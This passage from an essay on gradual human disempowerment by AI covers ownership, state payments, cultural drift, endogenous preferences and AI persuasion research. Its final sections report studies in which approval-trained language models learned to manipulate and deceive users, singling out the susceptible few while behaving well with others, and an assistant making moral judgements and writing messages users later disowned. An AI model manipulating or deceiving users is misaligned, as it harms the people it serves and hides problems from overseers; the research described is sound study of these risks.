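Wiblin asked Duvenaud almost the same question as Davidson's, which was why owning the AI systems wouldn't give people strong protection. Duvenaud pointed to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, who owned the land, had the political connections and mostly knew the entrepreneurs, yet largely missed out on the new wealth. His other example was the monarchy, which once owned everything and had absolute power but ended up with a ceremonial role and very little room for manoeuvre.

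The aristocrats' example warns more about owning the wrong things than about ownership itself. Some of them did very well from coal and city land, and the worst fall in farm rents came only after the 1870s, when cheap American grain arrived. Those who owned only farmland fell behind because the new fortunes came from factories and railways. Kulveit similarly doubts that people could protect themselves by buying index funds, which spread money across a whole stock market. Buying a share of everything is hard when the most valuable companies are new or not yet for sale.

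A participant in the thread added that, at the time, most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. If ordinary investors can buy into a company only once it is very valuable, they miss the earlier gains.

Kings are a closer parallel, because they kept their titles while losing control of the income. Kulveit's example is His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, which collects taxes in the king's name although he no longer has real say in how much it collects or how the money is spent. In 1760 George III surrendered the revenue from the Crown's estates to Parliament in return for a fixed allowance, and the Crown still legally owns the estates. A shareholder would be in much the same position if her company's AI systems decided what to pay her and she could not replace them.

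Another participant objected that kings did not lose power quietly and gradually. Charles I tried to overrule Parliament and was executed, James II lost his throne, and later kings gave way partly because they knew what might happen if they didn't. On this reading, the equivalent would be AI systems taking over some countries by force and others then giving in. That is much closer to the abrupt takeover that *Gradual Disempowerment* was meant to be an alternative to.

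The power that aristocrats and kings lost went to other people, such as manufacturers, ministers and eventually voters. These examples show that owners can lose their influence while keeping their property, but they support Davidson's prediction that some people would gain that influence at least as well as they support the idea that nobody would. Duvenaud says he has no "slam-dunk story" in which people eventually stop collecting a small rent. But he thinks they would be very vulnerable, because they would rely on property rights in an economy they neither ran nor understood.

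### Living on the state's money

The obvious remedy for concentrated ownership is to tax the owners and share out the money. In the country of 100 people, taking half of the owners' £70 and dividing it equally among everyone would give the 95 about £33 to spend. If they then spent a tenth of it differently, they would shift about £3.30 of output instead of nothing.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI companies to support citizens would shift people's dependence onto the state. The government could then obtain concessions from citizens by threatening to stop the payments. The payments would preserve some of the citizens' influence over what the economy produces, but they would also give the state more power over them at a time when it needed them less.

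Davidson replies that property rights already depend completely on the state to enforce them, so he doesn't see why they would depend on it more once people lived on capital instead of wages. Another participant answers that a worker whose savings are stolen can still earn a living, but a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. This is the better argument, because even if seizure became no more likely, people would have nothing to fall back on.

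Duvenaud adds that payments from the state could set citizens against one another. When people create their own wealth, one person can succeed without leaving others worse off. If they all live on a fixed fund, each has a reason to argue that the others' way of life deserves less of it. He concedes that they could also campaign together for a larger fund.

Davidson suggests giving people capital instead of an allowance. The government would tax AI, give everyone some money, require them to invest it, and let them draw only the returns. It would not have to vote for the payments every year. Growiec and colleagues call a similar policy universal basic capital and think it would work better than an income paid out of taxes, because each person's share would grow automatically with the economy. Under an income scheme, the capital would still belong to a few people, who would have strong reason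 to move it abroad or lobby for smaller payments.

However, Growiec and colleagues say that the policy would keep inequality down only if people could not sell or accumulate these holdings. The state would therefore have to enforce the rules for as long as the scheme lasted, so people would still depend on it, though less than they would for a monthly payment. A parliamentary majority could abolish either scheme. It would meet more resistance if nearly every voter already owned a share, but only as long as the government still had to care what voters thought.

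## Culture: what changes when ideas no longer need people to spread

People with money can direct what farms and factories produce, but money has much less influence on how people talk, what they believe or how they raise their children. Kulveit and colleagues therefore treat culture separately from the economy. They borrow their account of culture from Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who showed in the 1980s how to study ideas and customs with methods biologists use for species.

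On this account, culture evolves whenever ideas vary and people copy some more than others. People bake bread in many ways, for example, but their children and neighbours copy only some of the recipes, so over time a few become common and the rest disappear. The ideas people copy most need not be good for them. A bread recipe may spread because it feeds families well, but a chain letter spreads because readers fear bad luck if they throw it away.

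Until now, every idea has needed people to spread it. Kulveit and colleagues think this limited how much harm an idea could do, because one that ruined its community tended to disappear with it. In 1856 and 1857, for example, many Xhosa people in southern Africa killed their cattle and stopped planting crops after a young woman called Nongqawuse prophesied that the dead would return with better herds. Tens of thousands starved, and the movement collapsed.

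Kulveit and colleagues accept that this protection was far from perfect. Chinese families bound their daughters' feet for nearly a thousand years. The custom crippled the girls but didn't ruin the communities, so competition between communities did little to stop it.

The limit works better against quick ruin than against slow harm. Suppose each believer in an idea converts one person every two years. If the idea ruins believers so badly that they stop spreading it after a year, each converts half a person on average, so 1,000 believers recruit 500, who recruit 250, and the idea dies out. If the same damage takes ten years, each believer converts five people and the idea spreads.

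If automated accounts also win over 1,000 people a year, however many believers there already are, even the idea that ruins people within a year no longer dies out. The number of believers settles at 2,000, because the accounts recruit 1,000 each year and last year's believers recruit another 1,000. The idea ruins 2,000 people a year for as long as the accounts keep running. Kulveit and colleagues fear that a completely anti-human ideology could in this way last long enough to do its full damage.

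### Making, choosing, passing on and living by ideas

In *Machine culture* (2023), Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues divide cultural evolution into variation, transmission and selection, and argue that AI is changing all three at once. They compare this with Europe between 1300 and 1600, when gunpowder from China changed how people fought, the printing press changed how they passed ideas on, and a new admiration for the ancient world changed which ideas they favoured.

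The argument about human hosts needs a fourth role, the person who lives by an idea, because an idea can't help or harm anyone until somebody puts it into practice. Suppose a doctor devises a low-salt diet. An editor chooses it for his magazine, and a reader passes it on to her brother, who follows it for thirty years. Making an idea and passing it on take labour and cognition. Choosing an idea also depends on preferences, and living by it is a form of consent.

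AI can already do much of the work of making, choosing and passing on ideas. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, partly with a move that AlphaGo estimated a human player had a 1 in 10,000 chance of making. By a measure that Brinkmann and colleagues report, professional play had hardly improved since 1950 but improved suddenly after that match. Players copied some of AlphaGo's moves and invented others that were unlike either its moves or their own earlier ones. Recommender systems choose which songs and posts people come across, and chatbots pass on what they have learned from human writing. An AI agent can also follow a rule, but it can't live by an idea as people do, since it can't, for example, go hungry on a bad diet.

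Some researchers think AI resembles older technologies more than this suggests. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) reports an argument by Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues that large AI models are a cultural technology, like markets or the printing press, that reorganises what people have already made. If so, people still supply most of the ideas, often without knowing it. This describes chatbots better than AlphaGo Zero, a program that studied no human games and became stronger than any person by playing itself 4.9 million times in three days. Kulveit and colleagues also point out that earlier technologies still needed people. A printing press could make a thousand copies of a book, but people had to write it and want to read it.

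People also choose among machines. Companies train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, and customers can switch chatbots. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes this as a second selection process, in which human preferences shape how machines behave. People therefore keep some influence over ideas they no longer make themselves, though raters may reward a chatbot for agreeing with them.

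### How much of the web does AI write?

Making is the easiest of the four roles to measure, at least for text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) sampled 5.1 million web pages from 2019 to 2026 and corrected for AI detectors' errors. It estimates that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. The share had been growing by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 over the two years before. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found signs of AI authorship on only 10% of English-language pages in July. It used a single detector without correcting for its errors, which may explain part of the difference.

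The figures for new writing are much higher, because they leave out the many pages that date from before chatbots. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI on over a third of the pages published since ChatGPT came out. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) classed about 35% of new English-language websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. According to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026), the company Graphite sampled 55,400 articles and found that, within two years of ChatGPT's release, 48% of new articles were written mainly by AI. The share has stayed at around half since early 2025.

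These figures mostly show that machines have taken over the labour of writing. A roofer who asks a chatbot for a page about leaking gutters still decides whether to have a website and what to sell on it. Some pages also matter more than others. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 11.6% of pages on the web's most central sites, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, and on 27.5% of pages on the least central ones, which are mostly small businesses, local organisations and personal sites.

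Graphite also looked at which articles readers are likely to see. People had written 86% of the articles that ranked in Google Search and 82% of those that ChatGPT and Perplexity cited, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025). Google's algorithms and the chatbots picked these articles, so machines had already taken over part of the selection, even though they mostly selected human work.

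There is some evidence that AI narrows the range of ideas. Dolezal and colleagues found that AI-written sites were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than other sites were, and much more cheerful. Most of the Americans they surveyed also believed that AI was making the web less accurate and its style more uniform, but the researchers found no significant evidence of either.

### What happened to "delve"

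Counting web pages can't show whether people themselves have picked up AI's habits. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, searched 737,083 hours of podcasts, after screening out scripted speech, for words that ChatGPT uses unusually often. They estimated how often people would have used a word without ChatGPT by combining data on other words whose use had followed the same trend before its release.

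In science and technology podcasts, the share of episodes containing "delve" was about 44% above this estimate 13 to 18 months after the release. By the end of the data it had fallen to 15% below the estimate, while "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed up. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) also found a moderate shift towards chatbots' vocabulary in unscripted speech, but it found no significant rise for "delve" and could not establish that chatbots had caused the shift.

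An experiment by Yakura and colleagues shows the cause more clearly. They had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, the players described new pictures without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the other word 23% of the time.

In both the podcasts and the game, a machine supplied the word and people passed it on. People may also have rejected "delve", which began to decline around the time they learned to recognise it as a sign of AI writing. But OpenAI released a new model to free users at about the same time, so this explanation isn't certain. *Technohybridism* (2026) treats language change as an invisible-hand process to which machines now contribute, while people and institutions still select from what the machines produce. That fits "delve" well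 but "showcase" less well, because people can hardly reject a chatbot's word if they haven't noticed where it came from.

### Learning from machines, and machines on their own

*Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people would keep a machine's idea after the machine was gone. In the experiment, 1,155 people earned points by choosing routes through networks. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach much larger rewards later. Only one of the 600 people in the all-human groups discovered it, but a program learned it in under five minutes.

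In 15 other groups, three of the eight players in the first generation were such programs. Each person in later generations chose a player from the previous generation to learn from. In nine of these groups, people were still using the strategy four generations after the programs had left. By then, every player had learned through a chain of earlier players that began with a program.

In this experiment, AI only came up with the strategy. People chose it, taught it to one another and earned more by following it, so it would be odd to call them disempowered. But the experiment made choosing easy by showing people how well each possible teacher had scored, whereas someone who picks up a bad habit from a chatbot may not find out for years.

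AI agents can also develop customs without people. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, paired agents at random and had each pick a letter from a list. Both gained 100 points if they matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see its last five rounds, and the instructions didn't mention that it belonged to a group. Groups of 24 agents still settled on a single letter, mostly within 15 rounds, and groups of 200 did too. Menger gave a similar account of how money arose among human traders without anyone planning it.

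Testing the agents separately would not have predicted which letter their groups favoured. When the list had only two letters, agents with no memory picked each about equally often, yet their groups settled on one more often than the other. Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used the letter the group had not adopted. The share of these agents needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2% to 67% of the group, depending on the model and the letter.

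So a convention can form without human cognition or consent. But people still wrote the rules and set the rewards, and the convention was only a letter of the alphabet. All the agents in a group ran on the same model, and the experiment didn't test whether their customs spread to people.

Kulveit and colleagues offer a less clear-cut example from outside the laboratory. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes called itself Sydney and became moody or hostile. Users posted the conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the character entered the training data of later models. Llama 3.1, from a different company, will play Sydney after a few lines of prompting. They see this as an early case of a pattern that lasts because machines reproduce it easily. But people spread it first because it fascinated them, and companies now adjust their chatbots to suppress it.

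### Was drift ever under control?

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, thinks cultural drift under AI would be nothing new, because civilisation has never had much central control over its values. He thinks cultural and evolutionary forces could still change human values a great deal even if AI systems did what people wanted. This is the incoherence objection applied to culture, and the historical evidence largely supports him. Most Europeans in 1700 would have been appalled by what their descendants believe about God and marriage, and nobody planned the change.

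Kulveit and colleagues can accept all of this, because the limit they describe never depended on central control. A new belief about marriage, for example, had to occur to somebody, appeal to others, and leave enough of them able to raise or recruit the next believers. These requirements limited how far culture could drift, and they would no longer apply if ideas could spread without people.

Barnett could fairly answer that needing people to spread only loosely limited how harmful ideas could be. This limit allowed foot-binding and slavery, so it protected communities much better than it protected the people in them. Losing it would therefore matter mostly for the worst ideas, those that would once have destroyed the people who held them.

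Culture may also drift at a different speed. It took people years to learn to distrust spam email, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to produce and test new kinds of persuasion faster than people can learn to resist them. Davidson thinks longer lives would slow cultural change, which often happens because an older generation dies. Someone replying to his post points out that old people usually lose their influence well before they die, as they stop working and lose touch.

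### The audience that pays

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson agrees that cultures have had to keep people productive, and that this constraint would disappear once AI did the work. But he thinks people could still constrain culture as its audience. AI may make nearly all the films and songs, but if people keep most of the money, they will decide which ones succeed. He expects people who get hooked on harmful content to do visibly badly and lose status, while others copy those who are flourishing. An ideology that favoured human extinction would no longer weaken the economy of a society that adopted it, but it would still have to appeal to people, who have a strong instinct to survive.

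The network game gives Davidson some support, since Brinkmann and colleagues found that nearly 87% of players chose to learn from the highest scorer on offer. A participant in the discussion of Davidson's post was also hopeful, because AI could give every side witty writers. The court of Louis XVI had no writer on its own side nearly as witty as Voltaire, so it read him despite his hostile opinions. Even if pro-human groups paid for only 1% of all content, they might make it about as engaging as the rest, and people could then pick the side they preferred.

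Davidson's argument is most convincing for things that people buy. Nobody pays for a rumour or a way of greeting strangers, and advertisers pay for much of what people watch. Another participant asked why people already produce clickbait if human ownership of the machines is enough to keep culture healthy. The owners of a clickbait company may want it to make money regardless of what they would choose to read. Kulveit objects that culture largely forms an audience's wants, which would make the audience a less independent judge.

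An audience could also get everything it wanted while losing its influence over the wider culture. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of Indigenous peoples in North America, many of whom make more elaborate art and share it more widely than before but remain marginal in the states where they live. Similarly, people might enjoy excellent films while AI agents developed their own customs for trading or settling disputes. Davidson expects people to influence these customs indirectly, by preferring to deal with AI systems that are good for them, but that would work only if people understood the customs well enough to tell which systems those are.

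### Instinct and survival

Human biology also limits how far culture can drift. People get hungry, fear death and mostly love their children, which makes some ideas hard to accept.

Instincts such as hunger and fear would remain even if competition between communities no longer eliminated ruinous beliefs, but they restrain culture only where people choose which ideas to adopt. AI agents that settle on a convention among themselves have no such instincts to limit it.

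Instinct is also a poor defence against slow decline. Suppose people enjoyed the company of AI companions so much that most stopped having children. This could happen without anyone being unhappy or believing anything hostile to humanity. In the past, such a society would have run short of workers and soldiers, much as the Shakers, a celibate Christian sect, ran short of members when they could no longer find enough converts. If machines did the work, the society could stay prosperous even as its population died out.

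Some families would presumably still want children, and after enough generations their descendants would outnumber everyone else's. Selection would therefore still favour some human ways of life over others, but AI can change culture much faster than that. Podcasters picked up "delve", a word chatbots often use, in little more than a year.

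## Manufactured demand: are human preferences an independent input?

A podcaster who picks up the word "showcase" from chatbots probably thinks she chose it herself. People may likewise think they chose preferences that they picked up from others. The inputs reply treats preferences as something people contribute to the economy and to culture. But a critic can argue that if advertisers, employers and neighbours gave people those preferences, it is less clear what people were contributing.

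1. The economy and culture make the wants that they then satisfy.
2. If a system makes an input, that input cannot direct the system.
3. So human preferences have never directed the economy or culture, and AI cannot end an influence that they never had.

Someone who accepts this can still agree that people supply labour, thought and consent, and that AI may replace all three. But preferences matter most once machines do the work. The customers of an automated bakery contribute only their money and their taste in bread. If the bakery also created that taste, they would contribute hardly anything.

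### The squirrel and the wheel

The objection goes back to John Kenneth Galbraith (1958), in *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society*. Economists usually took people's wants as given and asked only how to satisfy them. Galbraith thought this made sense only if the wants began with the consumer. He imagined a man attacked each morning by demons that make him crave silk shirts one day and orange squash the next. We would have every reason to help him find the shirts. But if he had bred the demons himself, and each new shirt stirred them up further, we might wonder whether he needed more shirts or fewer demons. Galbraith thought it was similarly misguided to praise production for meeting wants that it creates.

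He described two ways production can create wants. One is emulation, as when a man sees his neighbour's new car and wants one too. The other is advertising, whose main purpose, he thought, is to create new wants. He called the result the dependence effect. He also thought that people can't badly need something a firm has to persuade them to want, since nobody has to tell a hungry man that he needs food.

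Galbraith argued that rich societies exaggerate the importance of producing more goods, which is a different claim from the critic's. A wish for silk shirts may be trivial and may come from an advertisement, but it still affects how many shirts the factory makes.

His later book *The New Industrial State* (1967) comes closer to the critic's argument. In the "accepted sequence", as he called it, consumers' preferences come first and firms try to meet them. The Nation's *This 50 Year-Old Economics Book Helps Explain the Corporate Republic* describes his alternative, the "revised sequence", in which large firms choose what they like from what their technology can produce. They then manage demand for what they have chosen, according to *The Economics of John Kenneth Galbraith*. If this were the whole truth, customers' orders would only reflect the firm's own earlier decisions.

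Even the largest firms could not always create demand for their products. In September 1957, a few months before *The Affluent Society* came out, Ford launched the Edsel after years of market research and with an enormous publicity campaign. Too few people bought the car, and Ford dropped it in 1959 after losing roughly $250 million.

### Hayek's taste for Jane Austen

Hayek answered Galbraith in *The 'Non Sequitur' of the 'Dependence Effect'* (1961). He accepted almost all of Galbraith's first premise, agreeing that people are probably born wanting only food, shelter and sex, and learn to want everything else by seeing others enjoy it. But he denied that a learned want must be unimportant. He pointed out that nobody wanted novels before somebody wrote one, and that his own taste for Jane Austen and Anthony Trollope did not originate with him. Schools deliberately teach children to like literature.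 If Galbraith's argument were sound, it would show that literature, music and painting are worthless.

Hayek accepted that what firms produce influences what people want, but he thought Galbraith had blurred this with a separate claim, which doesn't follow, that a particular producer can "determine" the wants of particular consumers. Each producer tries to, but so do its rivals, and the customer can still choose among their offers. Hayek thought that even if only one producer could reach each customer, people would soon take more notice of one another's example than of the producer's pressure.

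He also conceded that Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity" if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers want, but he thought producers in the economy he knew could not do this. His defence therefore depends on the limits of persuasion, which could change.

### Tastes picked up like an accent

Economists call preferences endogenous when the economic, political or cultural system that responds to them also forms them. In *Endogenous Preferences* (1998), Samuel Bowles reviewed the evidence that economic institutions form preferences. He counts any lasting reason for acting as a preference, whether a taste for ice cream or a rule against lying. A shopper who buys less coffee because the price has risen has changed her preferences only if the new habit lasts and also shapes what she does in other situations.

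Bowles thinks people acquire most tastes the way they acquire an accent, usually without meaning to. He cites research from the 1950s in which personal contact did considerably more than advertising to make people change brands of food and soap. What people value also depends on the society around them as well as their own way of life. In one anthropological study, farmers who belonged to a mainly herding tribe valued independence almost twice as much as farmers in mainly farming tribes did.

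Work can also change what people want. Robert Karasek studied Swedish workers from 1968 to 1974, when many employers were redesigning jobs. He found that workers whose jobs became more passive also became more passive in their leisure and in politics, while those whose jobs became more active became more active in both. Bowles warns that little of the evidence in this field would convince a confirmed sceptic. But if Karasek was right, the four human inputs are less separate than they look. A person who loses interesting work to a machine may also come to want less of a say in politics, even though nobody has tried to persuade her.

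All this supports the critic's first premise, but the second is much weaker. A state school may give a girl nearly all her political ideas, and she can still grow up to vote for closing it. The economy also feeds and trains its workers, but they still contribute labour to it.

The test of counterfactual dependence gives the same answer. If coffee drinkers wanted something else, their orders would change, wherever the wants came from.

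That answer seems incomplete, because output can depend on people's wants without people controlling it. The temperature of an office depends on the thermostat's dial, but the person who turns the dial controls the temperature. Similarly, if a producer could set people's wants, output would still depend on those wants, but the producer would control it.

### Influenced, set or disowned

Three situations are easy to confuse. Other people may influence a want, a producer may be able to set it at will, or a person may have a want she would reject if she learned how she acquired it.

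Nearly every want is influenced, as Hayek and Galbraith agreed, but this doesn't weaken the inputs reply. Most of the influence has come from other people, such as parents, friends, teachers and advertisers. If a boy likes rye bread because his grandmother baked it, the bakery's output depends partly on his grandmother, which is still human influence. The reply allows wants to have outside causes, as long as they don't simply repeat the decisions of whoever satisfies them.

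The reply would fail if producers could set what people want. Suppose 500 people in a town prefer tea and 500 prefer coffee. If a coffee roaster's advertising wins over ten tea drinkers, she will sell to 510 people, and her sales will still depend mostly on tastes she didn't choose. If she could set all 1,000 people's tastes, she would decide her own sales. Her customers would still order and pay, and they would be perfectly satisfied, but their orders would only reflect her decision.

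Even then, the reply would fail only for the wants she could set. If she could make people love coffee but couldn't make them want to work on Sundays, their wishes about Sundays would still count. It also matters who sets people's tastes. If a human roaster does, influence moves from 1,000 people to one, much as it does when a few people own all the machines, but if an AI system does so for purposes no person chose, humans lose their influence over the output.

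Wants that a person would disown raise a different problem. *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (Colburn, 2011) discusses a cinema that flashes single-frame adverts for ice cream during a film. Viewers start to want ice cream and believe they want it for its taste. Colburn calls the influence covert because it explains the desire only while it stays hidden from the viewer. A viewer who learns about the adverts either finds her own reasons for wanting ice cream or regards the desire as an unwelcome craving. By contrast, a woman who learns that she took up the harp because her mother played it can happily go on playing.

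The people in the cinema still affect how much ice cream it sells, even if they would reject the want that led them to buy it. Their preferences have influence, but some of that influence isn't worth much to them. A defender who says that people would lose something valuable therefore shouldn't count influence that comes from wants those people would reject.

### The fox and the grapes

People can also have wants of this kind without anyone trying to influence them. In *Sour grapes – utilitarianism and the genesis of wants*, the social theorist Jon Elster (1982) discusses the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster calls the fox's new preference adaptive, because the fox has it only because he can't get the grapes. If we judge by the fox's wants, keeping him from the grapes does him no harm. Elster asks why satisfying wants should be the standard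 of justice when the wants may come from a process that, in the words of his book *Sour Grapes*, "preempts the choice".

Elster distinguishes adaptation from learning. Suppose a farm worker dislikes the idea of the city, moves there, and comes to prefer it. If she has learned what city life is like, she will probably still prefer it after she moves back to the farm. If she starts preferring the farm again as soon as she returns, she may just be resigning herself to wherever she lives. He notes that the test isn't perfect, since an addict's new preference may be hard to reverse too.

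Elster also thinks rulers would fail if they deliberately tried to make their subjects content with little. The subjects' resignation is useful to the rulers, but people resign themselves because constant frustration is hard to bear. He agrees with Hayek that nobody has had much power to set other people's wants.

Adaptive preferences would make gradual disempowerment hard to detect. If people slowly lost the power to change how their town was run, many might stop wanting to change it and report being as satisfied as before in surveys. People can also become more dissatisfied when their opportunities improve. A study of American soldiers in the Second World War found that men in branches with good chances of promotion were more frustrated about promotion than men in branches with poor ones. Elster suggests, as one of several possible explanations, that men with better chances were no longer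 resigned to going without promotion. Complaints may therefore increase when people gain influence and decrease when they lose it.

### What 288 advertising budgets bought

Television advertising is a good test of how far producers can create wants, because firms have spent so much on it. *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability* (Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman, 2021) estimated its effect on the sales of 288 American brands of packaged consumer goods, such as soft drinks. Firms advertise more where they already expect to sell more, which can make adverts look more effective than they are. To avoid this, the study controlled for lasting differences between shops and for seasons and months, then used the remaining variation in advertising. The exact week and city in which an extra advert appears are partly accidental, because firms buy as much as 80% of their airtime well in advance, often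 in bulk.

For the median brand, 1% more advertising raised present and future sales by a total of 0.014%. At that rate, doubling the advertising would raise sales by about 1%. The mean effect was 0.023%, and for two thirds of the brands the researchers couldn't distinguish the effect from zero. Randomised experiments on American households in the 1980s had found an average of 0.05% for established products, which means doubling the advertising would raise sales by about 3.5%.

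The main estimates assume that 90% of an advert's effect carries over from each week to the next, so half of it would be gone in under seven weeks and nearly all of it within a year. When the researchers estimated the carryover from the data instead, the typical effect was similarly small.

Most of this advertising lost money. If a manufacturer's profit margin was 30% of the retail price, the median return on a week's advertising was minus 88%, so a dollar of advertising brought in about 12 cents. Only about a third of the brands did better with their whole advertising schedule than they would have with no advertising. Shapiro and colleagues suggest that managers may overestimate the effect of advertising, or may fear for their careers if a campaign turns out not to have worked.

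These results support Hayek's claim that no single producer determines what people want. They are less relevant to Galbraith's claim, which was about the combined effect of all producers. A soft-drink company's adverts may hardly affect its own sales because its rivals advertise too, even if all the adverts together make people much fonder of soft drinks. The study compares somewhat more advertising with somewhat less for one brand at a time, so it can't show what people would want if they had grown up without any. The combined effect of many rivals is influence that none of them controls, because none of them decides how much advertising there is in total.

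### Ten minutes with a persuasive machine

An AI system can answer objections, which a television advert can't. The largest experiment so far on persuasion by conversational AI is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, which Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published in *Science* in December 2025. In it, 19 language models tried to persuade nearly 77,000 people in Britain on 707 political issues. The researchers measured each person's agreement with a political statement on a scale from 0 to 100.

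In the average version of the experiment, a conversation moved people 9.4 points towards the position the AI was defending. The most persuasive version moved people 15.9 points, and those who had initially disagreed 26.1 points. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people still showed 36% to 42% of the original change.

Tailoring the arguments to each person added less than a point on average. Training a model to persuade raised its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and better instructions raised it by up to 27%. Both worked mainly by getting the model to make more factual claims in the conversation, and the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

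People resist persuasion more when they already have strong loyalties. Hause Lin and colleagues, in *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), had chatbots argue for one of the two main candidates before the 2024 American presidential election. On a 100-point scale, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, and one supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposition voters by around 10 points.

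Effects can also last longer than in Hackenburg's experiment. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that a conversation with GPT-4 Turbo had reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they favoured by about 20%, and that the effect had not faded after two months.

These are large effects for a single short conversation, but they are mostly effects on belief. If an AI tells a man that a bypass would take lorries away from his daughter's school, he may start to support it because his beliefs have changed, even though his preferences haven't. If the AI's claims are false, he will support things that don't serve his preferences, which is harmful but different from giving him new ones. The participants had also agreed to take part in a study, and many people outside one would have ended the conversation.

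On the other hand, each experiment tested one conversation or a few, with models that are now at least a year old. Some people talk to an assistant every day. Suppose a conversation moves someone 9 points, 40% of any change is left after a month, and she has a similar conversation every month. The change after each conversation then approaches

9 / (1 − 0.4) = 15 points.

So repetition would increase the effect, but only up to a limit, if later conversations worked as well as the first and the change kept fading at the same rate. If a rival assistant argued the opposite case just as often and just as well, the two effects would roughly cancel, so one assistant's influence depends heavily on whether she hears from anyone else.

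### Asking the machine what to feel

Experiments show what AI can do when researchers tell it to persuade. *Who's in Charge?*, by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, examined ordinary use in 1.5 million conversations with Claude. A program rated each conversation for three risks: that the user would come to believe something false, let the AI make a moral judgement for them, or let it make a decision that should reflect their own values.

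Severe cases were rare. The most common severe risk, false belief, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. About one in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user. The risks were concentrated in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health. But if people held 100 million conversations a day with an assistant and one in 2,000 carried a severe risk, that would be 50,000 conversations a day.

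The moral judgements are the most relevant to what people want. In some conversations Claude declared that a user's partner or relative was "toxic" or "narcissistic" and, without asking what mattered to the user, told her what to do about the relationship. In others, users repeatedly asked what to say to someone they were courting, and Claude wrote complete messages with emojis and told them to wait three or four hours before sending them. Some users later regretted sending what Claude had written, including one who said "it wasn't me".

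That remark is close to Colburn's idea of a want that someone would disown, although this user seems to be rejecting her words more than a desire. The study mostly measured the potential for harm, because a transcript seldom shows what a person did afterwards. It also didn't follow users long enough to see whether their values changed. The reported increase in risk comes from conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025, and it was clearest after May 2025. The researchers don't know the cause, and the kind of people who left ratings may have changed.

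Users gave these conversations more approval than average. The researchers acknowledge that people may simply like handing over some decisions. But a company that trains its assistant to win approval may also be training it to produce more of these conversations.

### When pleasing someone pays less than changing her

A system rewarded for satisfying people's wants can raise its score by getting better at satisfying them, or by changing people so that they want something easier to supply.

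Suppose a streaming service earns a point whenever Rosa enjoys a song it has chosen. Her taste is varied and hard to predict, so she enjoys 60% of its choices. At first she would enjoy only 30% of songs written to a certain formula, but after hearing ten she would acquire a taste for them and enjoy 90%. Over 100 songs, serving her present taste earns 60 points. Changing her taste earns 3 points from the first ten songs and 81 from the other ninety, for a total of 84.

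In general, let p be the share of songs she enjoys now, q the share she enjoys while her taste is changing, and r the share she enjoys afterwards. If the change takes k songs out of a total of T, it pays when

kq + (T − k)r > Tp.

Provided that r is greater than p, this is the same as

T > k(r − q) / (r − p).

For Rosa, the right-hand side is 10 × 0.6 / 0.3 = 20. A program will leave her taste alone if it is trained to maximise enjoyment over the next 15 songs, but will change her taste if it is trained to maximise enjoyment over the next 100. Nobody has to intend this, and the program doesn't need to represent taste at all. It only has to try enough sequences of songs on enough listeners for training to favour the sequences that score well.

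Whether Rosa is better off depends on which taste we use to judge. By her old taste, 100 varied songs are worth 60 points and 100 formulaic ones 30. By her new taste, the formulaic songs are worth 90 and the varied ones might be worth 40. Each taste ranks the songs that suit it higher, so counting satisfied wants can't tell us whether she is better off.

Micah Carroll and colleagues generalised this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). The standard mathematical model of a learning agent scores outcomes by a fixed rule. In their model, the rule changes with the person's preferences, and the agent's actions can change those preferences. They showed that training methods that assume fixed preferences can reward an AI for influencing people in ways they may not want. Shortening the period over which the AI collects rewards helps somewhat, as it does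 with Rosa, but it also discourages useful things that take time, such as teaching her to enjoy difficult music.

They then compared eight ways of defining what an AI should aim at when preferences change. Each either still allowed influence people wouldn't want or made the AI too cautious. For example, the service could always judge by the taste Rosa had when she signed up. It would then have no reason to push her towards the formula, but it would also keep playing her old favourites after a friend taught her to love opera.

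*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Marcus Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) later found a related effect in language models. Models trained to win approval from simulated users learned to manipulate and deceive them. When only 2% of the users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify those users and behaved well with everyone else, so an average across users could easily hide the problem. Simulated users can't show how often this happens to real people, but *Who's in Charge?* found a similar incentive in a more realistic setting. A model that Anthropic had trained to score answers for being helpful, honest and harmless sometimes gave higher scores to answers that were more likely to disempower the user.

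### From one influence among many to the main one

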